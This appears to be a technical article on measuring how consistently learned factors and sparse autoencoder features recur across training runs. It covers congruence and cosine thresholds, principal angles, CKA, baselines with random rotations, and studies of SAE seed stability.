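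Researchers have proposed cut-offs between 0.80 and 0.95, and *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes most of them as rules of thumb based on experience. One common standard, based on practitioners' judgments of how similar pairs of factors looked, treats 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and values above 0.95 as equality. A value of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, and 0.85 to 32 degrees.

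Significance tests don't provide a better cut-off. A value below 0.80 can be significant even when the factors are known to differ, because significance only shows that the factors are more similar than expected by chance, which is much weaker than showing that they are the same.

The chance level depends on the number of variables and on how the factors are matched. Korth and Tucker (1975), in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, estimated it by matching chance factor patterns in simulations. In a rough calculation with 10 variables, two random directions typically have an absolute congruence of about 0.3, but the best match among five random directions is usually near 0.5. With 512 variables, the same calculation gives only about 0.14 for the best match among 512 random directions.

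### Matched cosine similarity

The same formula applies to the direction vectors that a model learns, such as the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder. If run A has directions $a_i$ and run B has directions $b_j$, the matched cosine is

$$s_i = \frac{|a_i^\top b_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

where $\pi$ is the best one-to-one matching from the Hungarian algorithm. The absolute value is appropriate only when the sign of a factor is arbitrary. Some researchers square the cosine instead, so thresholds from different papers may not be comparable. A squared cosine of 0.5 is a cosine of 0.71, and a cosine of 0.8 is a squared cosine of 0.64.

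*Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) uses a stricter test for sparse autoencoder features. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which adds it to the reconstruction. Two features match only if the algorithm pairs them on both directions and both cosine similarities are at least 0.8.

Both directions are worth checking because a factor can have the same values in two runs but a different effect on the output. Suppose the data have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Run A's factors are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and run B's are $x_1$ and $x_2 - x_1$. The first factor has identical values in both runs, so its reliability is 1. In run A, increasing it while holding the other factor fixed moves the data point along (1, 0). In run B, $x_2$ has to increase too, so the point moves along (1, 1), and the cosine between the two directions is 0.71.

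Galperin and Köthe compared training runs of a nested dropout flow, an invertible network that learns to put the most important information in its first few factors. About six of the leading factors had squared correlations of at least 0.95 across seeds. But when they compared the changes that the factors produce in an image, the six best matches had squared cosines of only 0.54 to 0.87.

### The share of runs in which a factor recurs

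To score a factor over many runs, an analyst can choose a reference run and a threshold $t$, and then count how many of the other runs contain a match:

$$q_j = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne \text{ref}} \mathbf{1}\{s_{jk} \ge t\}.$$

Here $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between factor $j$ and its match in run $k$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The share is easy to understand but imprecise with few runs. With five other runs, a factor with a true recurrence rate of only 0.55 has a 5% chance of recurring in all of them and getting a share of 1. With 20 other runs, a factor needs a true rate of 0.86 to have the same chance.

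The count also depends on how the analyst combines the runs. If a factor has an independent 80% chance of recurring in each of five other runs, it appears in all five only about a third of the time. For one variational autoencoder, Galperin and Köthe averaged the matched similarities over all pairs of runs before applying the threshold. They counted 11 stable factors with three seeds and 9 with five.

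Setting a threshold also means judging which differences are too small to matter. Galperin and Köthe count a factor as stable if its squared cosine is at least 0.5. In their face images, shifting a factor's effect sideways by one pixel lowered its squared cosine to 0.25 or 0.30 on average, depending on the model. A factor that moves the mouth in both runs could therefore fail the test because the mouth is one pixel further left in one of them.

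### Comparing whole spaces

Principal angles measure how far apart two spaces are, regardless of the axes chosen within them. Let the columns of $E_A$ and $E_B$ form orthonormal bases for the two $k$-dimensional spaces. The singular values of $E_A^\top E_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The smallest angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each space. Each later angle is between the next closest pair, where each direction must be perpendicular to those already chosen from its space.

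Suppose that run A has perpendicular axes in a plane, and run B has axes in the same plane at 45 degrees to them. Then

$$E_A^\top E_B = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each axis of one run has an absolute cosine of 0.71 with each axis of the other. Both singular values of the cosine matrix are 1, so both principal angles are zero and the two runs span the same space.

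The mean squared cosine of the principal angles can hide a missing direction. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have angles of 0 and 90 degrees, which give a mean of 0.5. Two angles of 45 degrees give the same mean, so it is better to report all the angles, or at least the largest.

For two random $k$-dimensional subspaces in $D$ dimensions, the expected mean squared cosine is $k/D$. With 100 directions in a 512-dimensional space, this is 0.20. With 512 independent directions, both runs span the whole space, so every angle is zero even if no individual direction recurs.

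Kim (2026), in *Aggregated Latent Space Index for Binary, Ordinal, and Continuous Data*, combines principal angles with Tucker's congruence. For questionnaire data, the software refits the model on 1,000 bootstrap samples and aligns each fit to the original by Procrustes rotation. A dimension passes if its principal angle is at most 20 degrees and its congruence is at least 0.85. The software keeps the first $k$ dimensions, where $k$ is the largest number for which all of them pass. Because the alignment removes any rotation between the fits, high congruence doesn't show that each sample would produce the same axes without it.

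Linear CKA compares the arrangement of the inputs in the two runs. With the columns of both tables centered at zero,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z_A, Z_B) = \frac{\|Z_A^\top Z_B\|_F^2}{\|Z_A^\top Z_A\|_F\,\|Z_B^\top Z_B\|_F}.$$

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) is the cosine between the two runs' tables of dot products between inputs, $Z_AZ_A^\top$ and $Z_BZ_B^\top$. It doesn't fit a rotation, but unrelated runs still score above zero. For unrelated white features with $d$ factors and $n$ inputs, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 512 factors, that is 0.09 for 5,000 inputs and 0.51 for 500.

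Sankaran measures subspace stability as the average squared distance between each of $B$ aligned runs, $Z_b$, and their mean, $M$:

$$\mathrm{FSS} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \|Z_b - M\|^2.$$

This stability score is a distance, so zero means perfect agreement and higher values mean less stability. Multiplying all the features by 10 increases the score 100-fold, and doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles it. Scores from different models are therefore comparable only if their feature tables have the same size and scale.

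Dividing by the average squared norm of the runs removes the scale. If each of the $B$ runs has single-run reliability $\rho_1$ and the same total variance, the expected result is $(1-\rho_1)(1-1/B)$, ignoring any noise that the alignment fits. With a reliability of 0.8, this is 0.10 for two runs and 0.19 for 20, even though the runs are equally stable. Multiplying by $B/(B-1)$ gives 0.20 for any number of runs.

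"Stability" can also refer to a property of a single run. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) splits the columns of one representation into two random halves, computes the distances between inputs from each half, and correlates their ranks. A high score means that half of the factors are enough to recover the arrangement of the inputs. In one case, rotating a representation onto its principal axes reduced this score from 0.903 to nearly zero, even though CKA between the original and rotated versions was 1. The score could help someone who plans to study a subset of factors, but it doesn't show whether the factors would reappear in a new run.

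### Selection stability

Sankaran defines the selection stability of aligned factor $k$ as the share of runs in which a selection rule, $S$, chooses it to predict an outcome, $y$:

$$\mathrm{SS}_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\{k \in S(Z_b, y)\}.$$

A factor that the rule chooses in 14 of 20 runs scores 0.70. In Sankaran's procedure, the rule chooses a factor if lasso gives it a nonzero coefficient in at least a share $\pi$ of the random halves of the data. Under suitable assumptions, the expected number of false choices in one run is at most

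$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p},$$

where $p$ is the number of candidate factors and $q$ is the expected number that lasso selects. With 100 candidates, five expected selections and $\pi = 0.9$, the bound is 0.31. It applies to the choice within a run and doesn't account for differences between seeds.

Selection stability measures usefulness as well as recurrence. A factor that recurs perfectly in every run scores close to zero if it is irrelevant to the outcome, while a noisier factor can score 1 if it is still the best available predictor. When two factors contain almost the same information, lasso may select one in half of the runs and the other in the rest, so each scores 0.5 even though the information is useful in every run.

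### What changes between the runs

A stability score supports a claim only about whatever the researcher varied.

| What changes | What a recurring factor suggests |
|---|---|
| Seed only | The same training recipe finds it repeatedly in these data |
| Seed and data sample | It doesn't depend on which examples the sample contains |
| Population | It also occurs in a different group or setting |
| Hyperparameters | It doesn't depend on these particular settings |

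Suppose that 60% of a factor's variance is common to all runs, 30% depends on the data sample, and 10% depends on the seed. Two runs with different seeds on the same sample correlate at 0.9, but two runs with different samples and seeds correlate at 0.6. Averaging five seeds on one sample reduces only the seed variance, from 0.10 to 0.02, so two such averages from different samples correlate at $0.6/0.92 = 0.65$. The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.88, but that value applies only if each of the five runs has its own sample.

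Li and Ni suggest deciding before the analysis which settings to average over. Averaging over a setting makes sense if the reported result does not mention it and its values are interchangeable. Seeds usually meet both conditions, but dictionary sizes do not, because researchers normally report the size and larger dictionaries may produce different features. Scores for different sizes should be reported separately, since a pooled average can hide the fact that a factor recurs reliably at one size and never at another.

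*Replicability-Gated Hierarchies*, a guide to software for factor analysis, measures how stable factors are when only the data sample changes. The method fits the factors separately in two random halves of the respondents, uses each half's weights to score everyone, and correlates the matched scores. In an example with 25 personality questions, 875 respondents and 10 random splits, the least stable factor in a five-factor solution had a median correlation of 0.97. In a seven-factor solution, the least stable factor had a median of 0.58 and a low of −0.24, although the median for the whole solution was still 0.87. The guide therefore recommends looking at the weakest factor. It uses 0.90 as the minimum for replication, but describes this cut-off as a convention rather than a test.

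Ahmed and colleagues varied the population instead. They trained models to outline tumors or normal structures in brain scans, then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model. The adult tumor model shared 58.9% of its features with a model for children's tumors, 43.2% with one for tumors in patients from sub-Saharan Africa, and 36.1% with one for healthy brains. Interpreting these percentages requires the share for two models trained on the same population from different seeds. If that share were 60%, the difference between adults and children would explain almost none of the mismatch in the first pair.

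### Why a few strong factors can dominate an average

Suppose two runs each have 11 uncorrelated directions. One has a variance of 10 and is identical in both runs. The other ten each have variance 1 and are unrelated between the runs. The table shows the scores with unlimited data.

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Per-dimension reliability, with one axis along each direction | 0.09 |
| Per-dimension reliability, with the strong direction spread equally over all columns | 0.50 |
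| Cosine between the two tables after the best rotation | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.91 |

When each axis lies along one direction, one column has a correlation of 1 between runs and the other ten have 0, so the average is 1/11. Applying the same rotation to both runs can spread the strong direction across all 11 columns. Half of the variance in every column then comes from the shared signal, so every column has a correlation of 0.50. Standardizing the columns afterward does not undo this, because each column already contains part of the strong direction.

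CKA gives the strong direction even more weight because it squares the variances: $10^2/(10^2 + 10 \cdot 1^2) = 0.91$. The effect can also be large in real representations. In one of Raju's experiments, removing only the leading principal component reduced CKA with the original representation to 0.27.

All of these values are correct. The shared direction accounts for half of the total variance but is only one of 11 directions. To show both facts, an analyst can use the principal axes of the average run and plot each column's reliability against its variance.

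### Building baselines

A baseline is the score the same procedure gives when the runs have nothing relevant in common. Its calculation has to repeat every step of the original analysis, including the matching, because matching picks out the largest similarities even in noise.

One baseline, described in the section on computing the rotation, shuffles the inputs of one trained run to test whether two runs represent the same inputs similarly. Kim's software instead tests whether the data contain common factors at all. It shuffles the raw data separately for each variable before fitting the model, which preserves each variable's distribution but removes the relations between variables. The software keeps a dimension only if it explains more variance than the 95th percentile of the shuffled fits.

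A random rotation tests whether a score depends on the individual axes. To draw a Haar-random rotation, which has no preferred direction:

1. Fill a $d \times d$ matrix with independent standard normal numbers.
2. Use a QR decomposition to write it as an orthogonal matrix times an upper triangular one.
3. Flip the signs of the orthogonal matrix's columns where the matching diagonal entries of the triangular matrix are negative.

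The analyst then rotates one run and repeats the permutation matching, but not the Procrustes fit, which would undo the rotation. If the original axes match much better than the rotated ones, the axes recur to some extent across seeds. The rotation should not change CKA, so recomputing it is a useful check on the code.

Untrained models show how much agreement comes from the architecture and the inputs. The analyst initializes the model with several seeds, computes the factors for the same inputs, and applies the same alignment and score. Sankaran's random image patches gave the most stable features, so high stability alone is not evidence of successful learning.

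Galperin and Köthe found that far fewer factors recurred between seeds when their flows included layers that could learn to mix all the factors. The full model had these layers and 2,352 factors. After 100 epochs of training, an average of 47 factors recurred between two seeds, and 39 of these were among the 100 most important. Without the mixing layers, about 1,830 recurred.

The simpler models looked far more stable because they started with one factor per pixel and color channel and could not rotate away from those axes. Most of the matching factors still represented a single pixel value and contained little more than noise. In one version, only 4 of the 100 most important factors recurred. Comparing two untrained copies of this architecture would have exposed the problem, because they would have matched on essentially every factor.

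### A check with randomly rotated factors

Galperin and Köthe also used random rotations to test their stability score. The score uses the decoder's Jacobian, a matrix whose columns show how the image changes when each factor changes slightly. They computed the squared cosines between the columns from two runs, averaged them over 256 images, matched the factors, and counted a match as stable if its average was at least 0.5.

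A separate random rotation was applied to the factors of each of two trained models. Almost no individual factor should survive this, but the raw squared cosine still counted 527 of the 2,352 factors as stable.

Randomly rotated runs can appear to share factors when the columns of their effect matrices have unequal lengths. Suppose a model has two factors whose effects are the columns (10, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes the columns to (7.1, 0.7) and (−7.1, 0.7). The original columns were perpendicular, but the rotated ones have a squared cosine of 0.96 because the stronger factor dominates both. Randomly rotating another run also gives columns that lie along nearly the same line, so the two runs appear to match.

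With many factors, the expected squared cosine between two randomly rotated columns is about

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction of the data. For the face images, this is 0.084, compared with 0.0004 for random directions in a space with 2,352 dimensions. Matching then picks the most similar columns. Even a linear model based on principal components had 338 false matches after random rotation, while a model with equal variances had none.

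To correct the score, Galperin and Köthe replace $J$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix before comparing the columns. As in the Procrustes solution, this matrix is $UV^\top$, where $J = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition. In the small example, the replacement turns the rotated effects into perpendicular vectors of length 1, so the stronger factor no longer dominates.

| Comparison | Raw squared cosine | Nearest orthogonal matrix |
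|---|---|---|
| Two trained models | 116 | 121 |
| A trained model and a rotated one | 5 | 0 |
| Two rotated models | 527 | 0 |

The raw score did not inflate the result for the trained models, because their training objective had already made the columns almost perpendicular. For a model without nearly perpendicular columns, the raw score could produce hundreds of false matches.

The correction cannot detect agreement that comes from the architecture, so the models without mixing layers still appear very stable. If the columns are far from perpendicular, the directions in the nearest orthogonal matrix may also differ substantially from the effects the factors produce. A large gap between the raw and corrected counts is therefore a reason to inspect the individual factors.

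### What to report

1. What changed between the runs, how many runs there were, and which ones failed or were left out. Galperin and Köthe, for example, list the seeds that diverged and their replacements.
2. The transformations that the alignment allowed, and the inputs used to fit and to score it.
3. The exact formula, including whether it squares cosines or ignores signs, and whether higher or lower values mean more stability.
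4. Any threshold, the reason for choosing it, and the results at a few nearby thresholds.
5. At least one score for the shared space and one for individual factors.
6. The distribution of scores over factors, including the lowest, together with the variance of each factor.
7. The single-run reliability, even if the main analysis uses the average of several runs.
8. The baselines, with the same alignment and matching steps as the real comparison.
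9. The uncertainty across runs. Six runs give 15 pairs, but these are not 15 independent results, because each run appears in five of them.

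## Matching sparse autoencoder features within one model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from the activations of a trained model. Two SAEs with different seeds can be trained on the same activations, so their features already share a coordinate system and need no rotation. The analyst only has to match the features of one SAE to those of the other, though many features have no counterpart.

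### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be the vector of $d$ activations that a language model computes at one layer for one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The SAE's encoder turns $x$ into a code $z$ with $F$ entries, one per feature, and its decoder reconstructs $x$ from the code:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i e_i.$$

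The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of the code to zero and never returns a negative number. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $e_i$, is the decoder direction of feature $i$. The feature adds $z_i e_i$ to the reconstruction, where $z_i$ is its activation.

In the original design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU and training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes large codes, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Halving $z_i$ and doubling $e_i$ would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training usually holds every decoder direction at length 1. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because it keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

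The dictionary, the full set of decoder directions, has many more directions than the activation space has dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 activations per token at each layer, and one of the main studies of seed dependence used dictionaries of 16,384 features for it, with 64 active at a time. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three concepts as long as only one is active at a time. If all three are equally active, they add up to zero, which is the same activation as when none are active. A large dictionary therefore works only if the codes are sparse.

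### Why there is nothing to rotate

The L1 sparsity penalty removes the rotational freedom that made alignment necessary for other models. If a token activates one of two features, with the code (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation changes the code to (0.71, 0.71), which activates both features and raises the penalty from 1 to 1.41.

Rotating the decoder directions within the activation space would also be a mistake. Both SAEs reconstruct the same vectors, so adding a direction has the same effect on the model whichever SAE it came from. A fitted rotation would change the directions the SAE learned and could create agreement by chance.

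Only the order of the features remains arbitrary, as Paulo and Belrose note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026).

### Matching by decoder cosine

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two features' decoder directions. The sign matters because feature activations are never negative, so a feature that adds $e_i$ cannot replace one that adds $-e_i$. Researchers commonly require a cosine of at least 0.7 for a match, which is well above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.14.

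An analyst can pair the features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, or match each feature of run A with its nearest neighbor in run B. The average cosine from nearest-neighbor matching is never lower than the one-to-one average, because several features can share the same best match. Suppose two features of run A have cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with the same feature of run B, and both have a cosine of 0.1 with B's only other feature. The nearest-neighbor average is 0.925, but the best one-to-one average is 0.525. The nearest-neighbor average also depends on the direction of the comparison, and is 0.525 when each feature of run B is matched with its nearest neighbor in run A.

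A threshold does not remove the bias from nearest-neighbor matching. If a feature of run B points halfway between two perpendicular features of run A, its cosine similarity with each is 0.707. Matching with a threshold of 0.7 then counts both of A's features as recurring, although run B has merged them into one.

The choice between nearest-neighbor and Hungarian matching has made little difference at this threshold. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of common features with either method, since the Hungarian algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbors. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that 97.8% of the features matched by at least one method were matched by both. Finding nearest neighbors also takes much less compute, which matters when comparing dozens of large dictionaries. One-to-one matching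 is safer when a dictionary contains many near-duplicates.

Two features with a high decoder cosine can still respond to different tokens, because the measure doesn't include the encoder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many pass a test of their effects on the model's output. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed the output test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

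### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose compute one Hungarian matching from the encoder directions and another from the decoder directions. They count two features as shared only if both matchings pair them and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. The SAEs they compare were trained on the same data in the same order and differ only in their random initial weights.

By this rule, two TopK SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%.

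Across nine SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one. If every feature in the Pythia SAE had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others. Features therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, and adding seeds matched fewer additional features than equal chances would predict. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the observed shares and concluded that some features would never have a counterpart among a small number of runs.

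Gerasimov and colleagues measured more precisely how likely each feature is to recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and chose one as the reference. For each of its features, they computed the share of the other 95 SAEs in which the nearest feature met a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of each share is at most 0.05.

The average was about 0.75, so roughly three quarters of the features in one run had a match in another, but few individual features were close to this average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. For this layer and dictionary size, they found that 45% to 52% of features were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable.

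The figures of 75% and 42% are not directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues did not require encoder directions to match and studied a different model with a smaller dictionary. But even on a version of Pythia-160M with about 33,000 features, they found that 57% of features at layer 7 were stable, so at least 54% had a match in an average run. The matching rule may explain part of the remaining gap, but the studies also used different activations and amounts of training data.

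The type of SAE matters too. The table shows results for SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. Explained variance (EV) is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE | Average active features | EV | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
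| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct the activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK, even at similar sparsity. But better reconstruction does not always reduce stability. JumpReLU with 93 active features matches the explained variance of TopK with 80 and has about a third as many unstable features.

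Allowing more active features made TopK SAEs less stable in both studies. The drop was much sharper in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$, and almost none with $k = 256$.

Longer training increases the overlap up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8%.

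The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries on Pythia-160M overlapped less. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the size from 16,384 to 65,536 features on several models. The share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

The baseline was a set of SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Their share of stable features was far lower than for the trained model across a wide range of cosine thresholds, so SAE training alone does not produce that much recurrence.

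An analyst may be able to identify the less reliable features without training more SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding* combines six statistics from a single run into a score, including how crowded a feature's neighborhood is. A randomly chosen stable feature scored higher than a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% when the score used only how often a feature was active.

### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

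A new SAE can fail to reproduce a feature because it missed that part of the activation space or because it divided that part differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation.

The unstable decoder directions are less evenly spread over the space than the stable ones, as measured by effective rank. The effective rank of a set of directions is close to the full dimension if they spread evenly and lower if they concentrate in part of the space. In samples of equal size, it was about 498 for unstable features and 621 for stable ones, out of 768.

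The $r$ main directions of one run's unstable features captured nearly as much of the variance of another run's unstable features as that run's own $r$ main directions did. The unstable features of different runs therefore span similar subspaces, even though the individual features do not match.

However, the subspace has an effective rank of 498, which is most of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture 65% of the variance on average. More specific evidence comes from a linear classifier trained to recognize one run's unstable features from their decoder directions. It worked almost as well on another run, though it was far from perfect on either.

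Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could cause instability, using artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

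Any two non-parallel directions in a plane span it, so many sets of directions can reconstruct the data about equally well. This resembles the rotational freedom of factor analysis, but is confined to a small part of the space. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, though Gerasimov and colleagues note that it may not explain all of them in real models.

Unstable features also contribute less to the reconstruction. In GPT-2 they were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable features. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still reduced explained variance much less, and it had a smaller effect on the model's next-token predictions. The main features of an SAE therefore depend less on the seed than the overall share of recurring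 features suggests.

### Consistency as a goal of training

Some researchers expect less from SAEs because the learned features depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose describe the features as a pragmatically useful way to divide up the activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends presenting the features as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting their stability across seeds along with the reconstruction loss.

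In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should make SAEs more consistent. If the features change with every run, researchers have to repeat the laborious work of interpreting them, and others cannot easily replicate the results. Consistency also matters when someone publishes features learned from private data, because outsiders cannot check them against the data.

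The score is the average cosine similarity between matched features, ignoring sign. It reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. This average does not show how many pairs match closely, so it can't be compared directly with the findings that 30% or 42% of features were shared.

Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem about sparse codes. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition if no two different codes with at most $k$ active features give the same reconstruction. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and perfectly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied data with $k$-sparse codes, they must be identical up to the order and scale of their features.

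For $F$ features with $k$ active, the theorem guarantees this with a set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ suitable data points. This is 940,800 points for 16 features with three active, and a number with more than 360 digits for 16,384 features with 64 active. Much smaller sets may be enough. Song and colleagues tested the small case with 50,000 points, and TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs.

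In that test, the SAEs had the correct number of features and the TopK versions had the correct $k$, but nobody knows either number for a real language model. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error. The spark condition fails for features like the 20 in a plane, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. When the condition fails, two different sparse codes can give the same activation.

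Song et al.'s results favor TopK over ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov et al., found the opposite on language models. The results may disagree because the studies had different numbers of dead features, which never activate. A dead feature receives little or no training signal, so it may stay close to its random starting direction and match nothing in another run.

### Tying the dictionary to the data

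Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to improve consistency by restricting where the decoder directions can go. They group the activations into clusters and put the cluster centers in the rows of a matrix $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $D$ is a decoder direction. The entries of $W$ are nonnegative and each of its rows sums to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of cluster centers. $\Lambda$ allows a small deviation from this average. The idea is that directions tied to real data have less freedom to differ between seeds.

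On DINOv2, the average matched cosine over four runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for ordinary TopK SAEs, and reconstruction was almost as good. This is a large gain, but the published pseudocode initializes $W$ as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ at zero, so all runs that use the same cluster centers start with identical dictionaries.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue that this shared start explains the stability. They tested this by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting dictionary. The distances below are 1 minus the average matched cosine, so lower values mean more agreement. $R^2$ measures reconstruction quality.

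| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | $R^2$, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | $R^2$, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK | Shared | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. In these tests, the archetypal constraint was not needed for the improvement in stability and reduced it.

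In another experiment on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung randomly initialized $W$ and $\Lambda$ in the archetypal SAEs, so that two runs started with different dictionaries. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from each feature to its nearest neighbor in the other run fell from 0.88 to about 0.35. It fell faster for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, reaching about 0.17.

The evidence against the original explanation is strong in the settings tested, but these were narrow. The image experiment used only pictures of rabbits, and the language experiments used one layer of one model. Brzozowski and Chung did not vary the hyperparameters, and they acknowledge that longer training might change the order of the results. They also do not dispute that the constraint may have other benefits, such as keeping features close to real data.

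Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They could argue that a fixed starting dictionary is a legitimate part of their method because it helps different users get similar features. That would be a good reason to use it, but the agreement would no longer be evidence that the data determine the features.

Brzozowski and Chung also point out that a large common mean inflates the cosine between cluster centers, as it inflates Tucker's congruence. The average cosine was 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for Pythia-160M, and centering the activations reduced both to almost zero. Their experiments use centered activations, so this problem does not affect the table.

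### How a shared start imitates stability

If two runs start with the same decoder direction and training turns it by 30 degrees in each run, but toward unrelated directions, the cosine between the two results is $\cos^2 30^\circ = 0.75$. This passes the usual threshold of 0.7, even though the match comes entirely from the shared starting point.

The same problem can arise by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped an earlier study match features between neighboring layers with the Hungarian algorithm.

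An analyst can test for a shared start in four steps:

1. Compute the distance between the dictionaries before training. For random dictionaries of the size in the Pythia experiment, the average nearest-neighbor distance should be about 0.87. A value near zero means that the runs share a start.
2. Track the distance during training. If the data determine the features, runs with different starts should move closer together.
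3. Repeat the comparison with an independent random start for each run, and leave everything else about the method unchanged.
4. Give the shared start to an ordinary SAE. If it becomes equally stable, the new method doesn't deserve the credit.

It also helps to vary the initial weights and the data order separately. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues changed the initial weights but kept the data order fixed, so their results give little evidence about sensitivity to data order. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Fel and colleagues changed the data order and the encoder's initial weights but kept the initial decoder directions fixed. Fel and colleagues' archetypal results therefore give little evidence about sensitivity to the starting dictionary.

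### Aligned training and pooled dictionaries

In a second paper, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose their own way to make SAEs more consistent. In ordinary SAEs, the dot product between a feature's encoder and decoder directions is close to 1 for many features but close to 0 for others. The features near 0 are less likely to have a close match in another SAE. Aligned training forces the dot product to be exactly 1 for every feature by computing the encoder direction $w_i$ from a freely trained vector $a_i$:

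$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i^\top e_i}{\|e_i\|^2}\, e_i.$$

The value 1 comes from the simple case where a single active feature reconstructs $x$ perfectly and there are no biases. Then $x = (w_i^\top x)\,e_i$, and multiplying both sides by $w_i^\top$ and dividing by $w_i^\top x$ gives $w_i^\top e_i = 1$.

For TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, aligned training gave a higher average nearest-neighbor cosine similarity between seeds throughout training. It also improved reconstruction in many settings and left almost no dead features.

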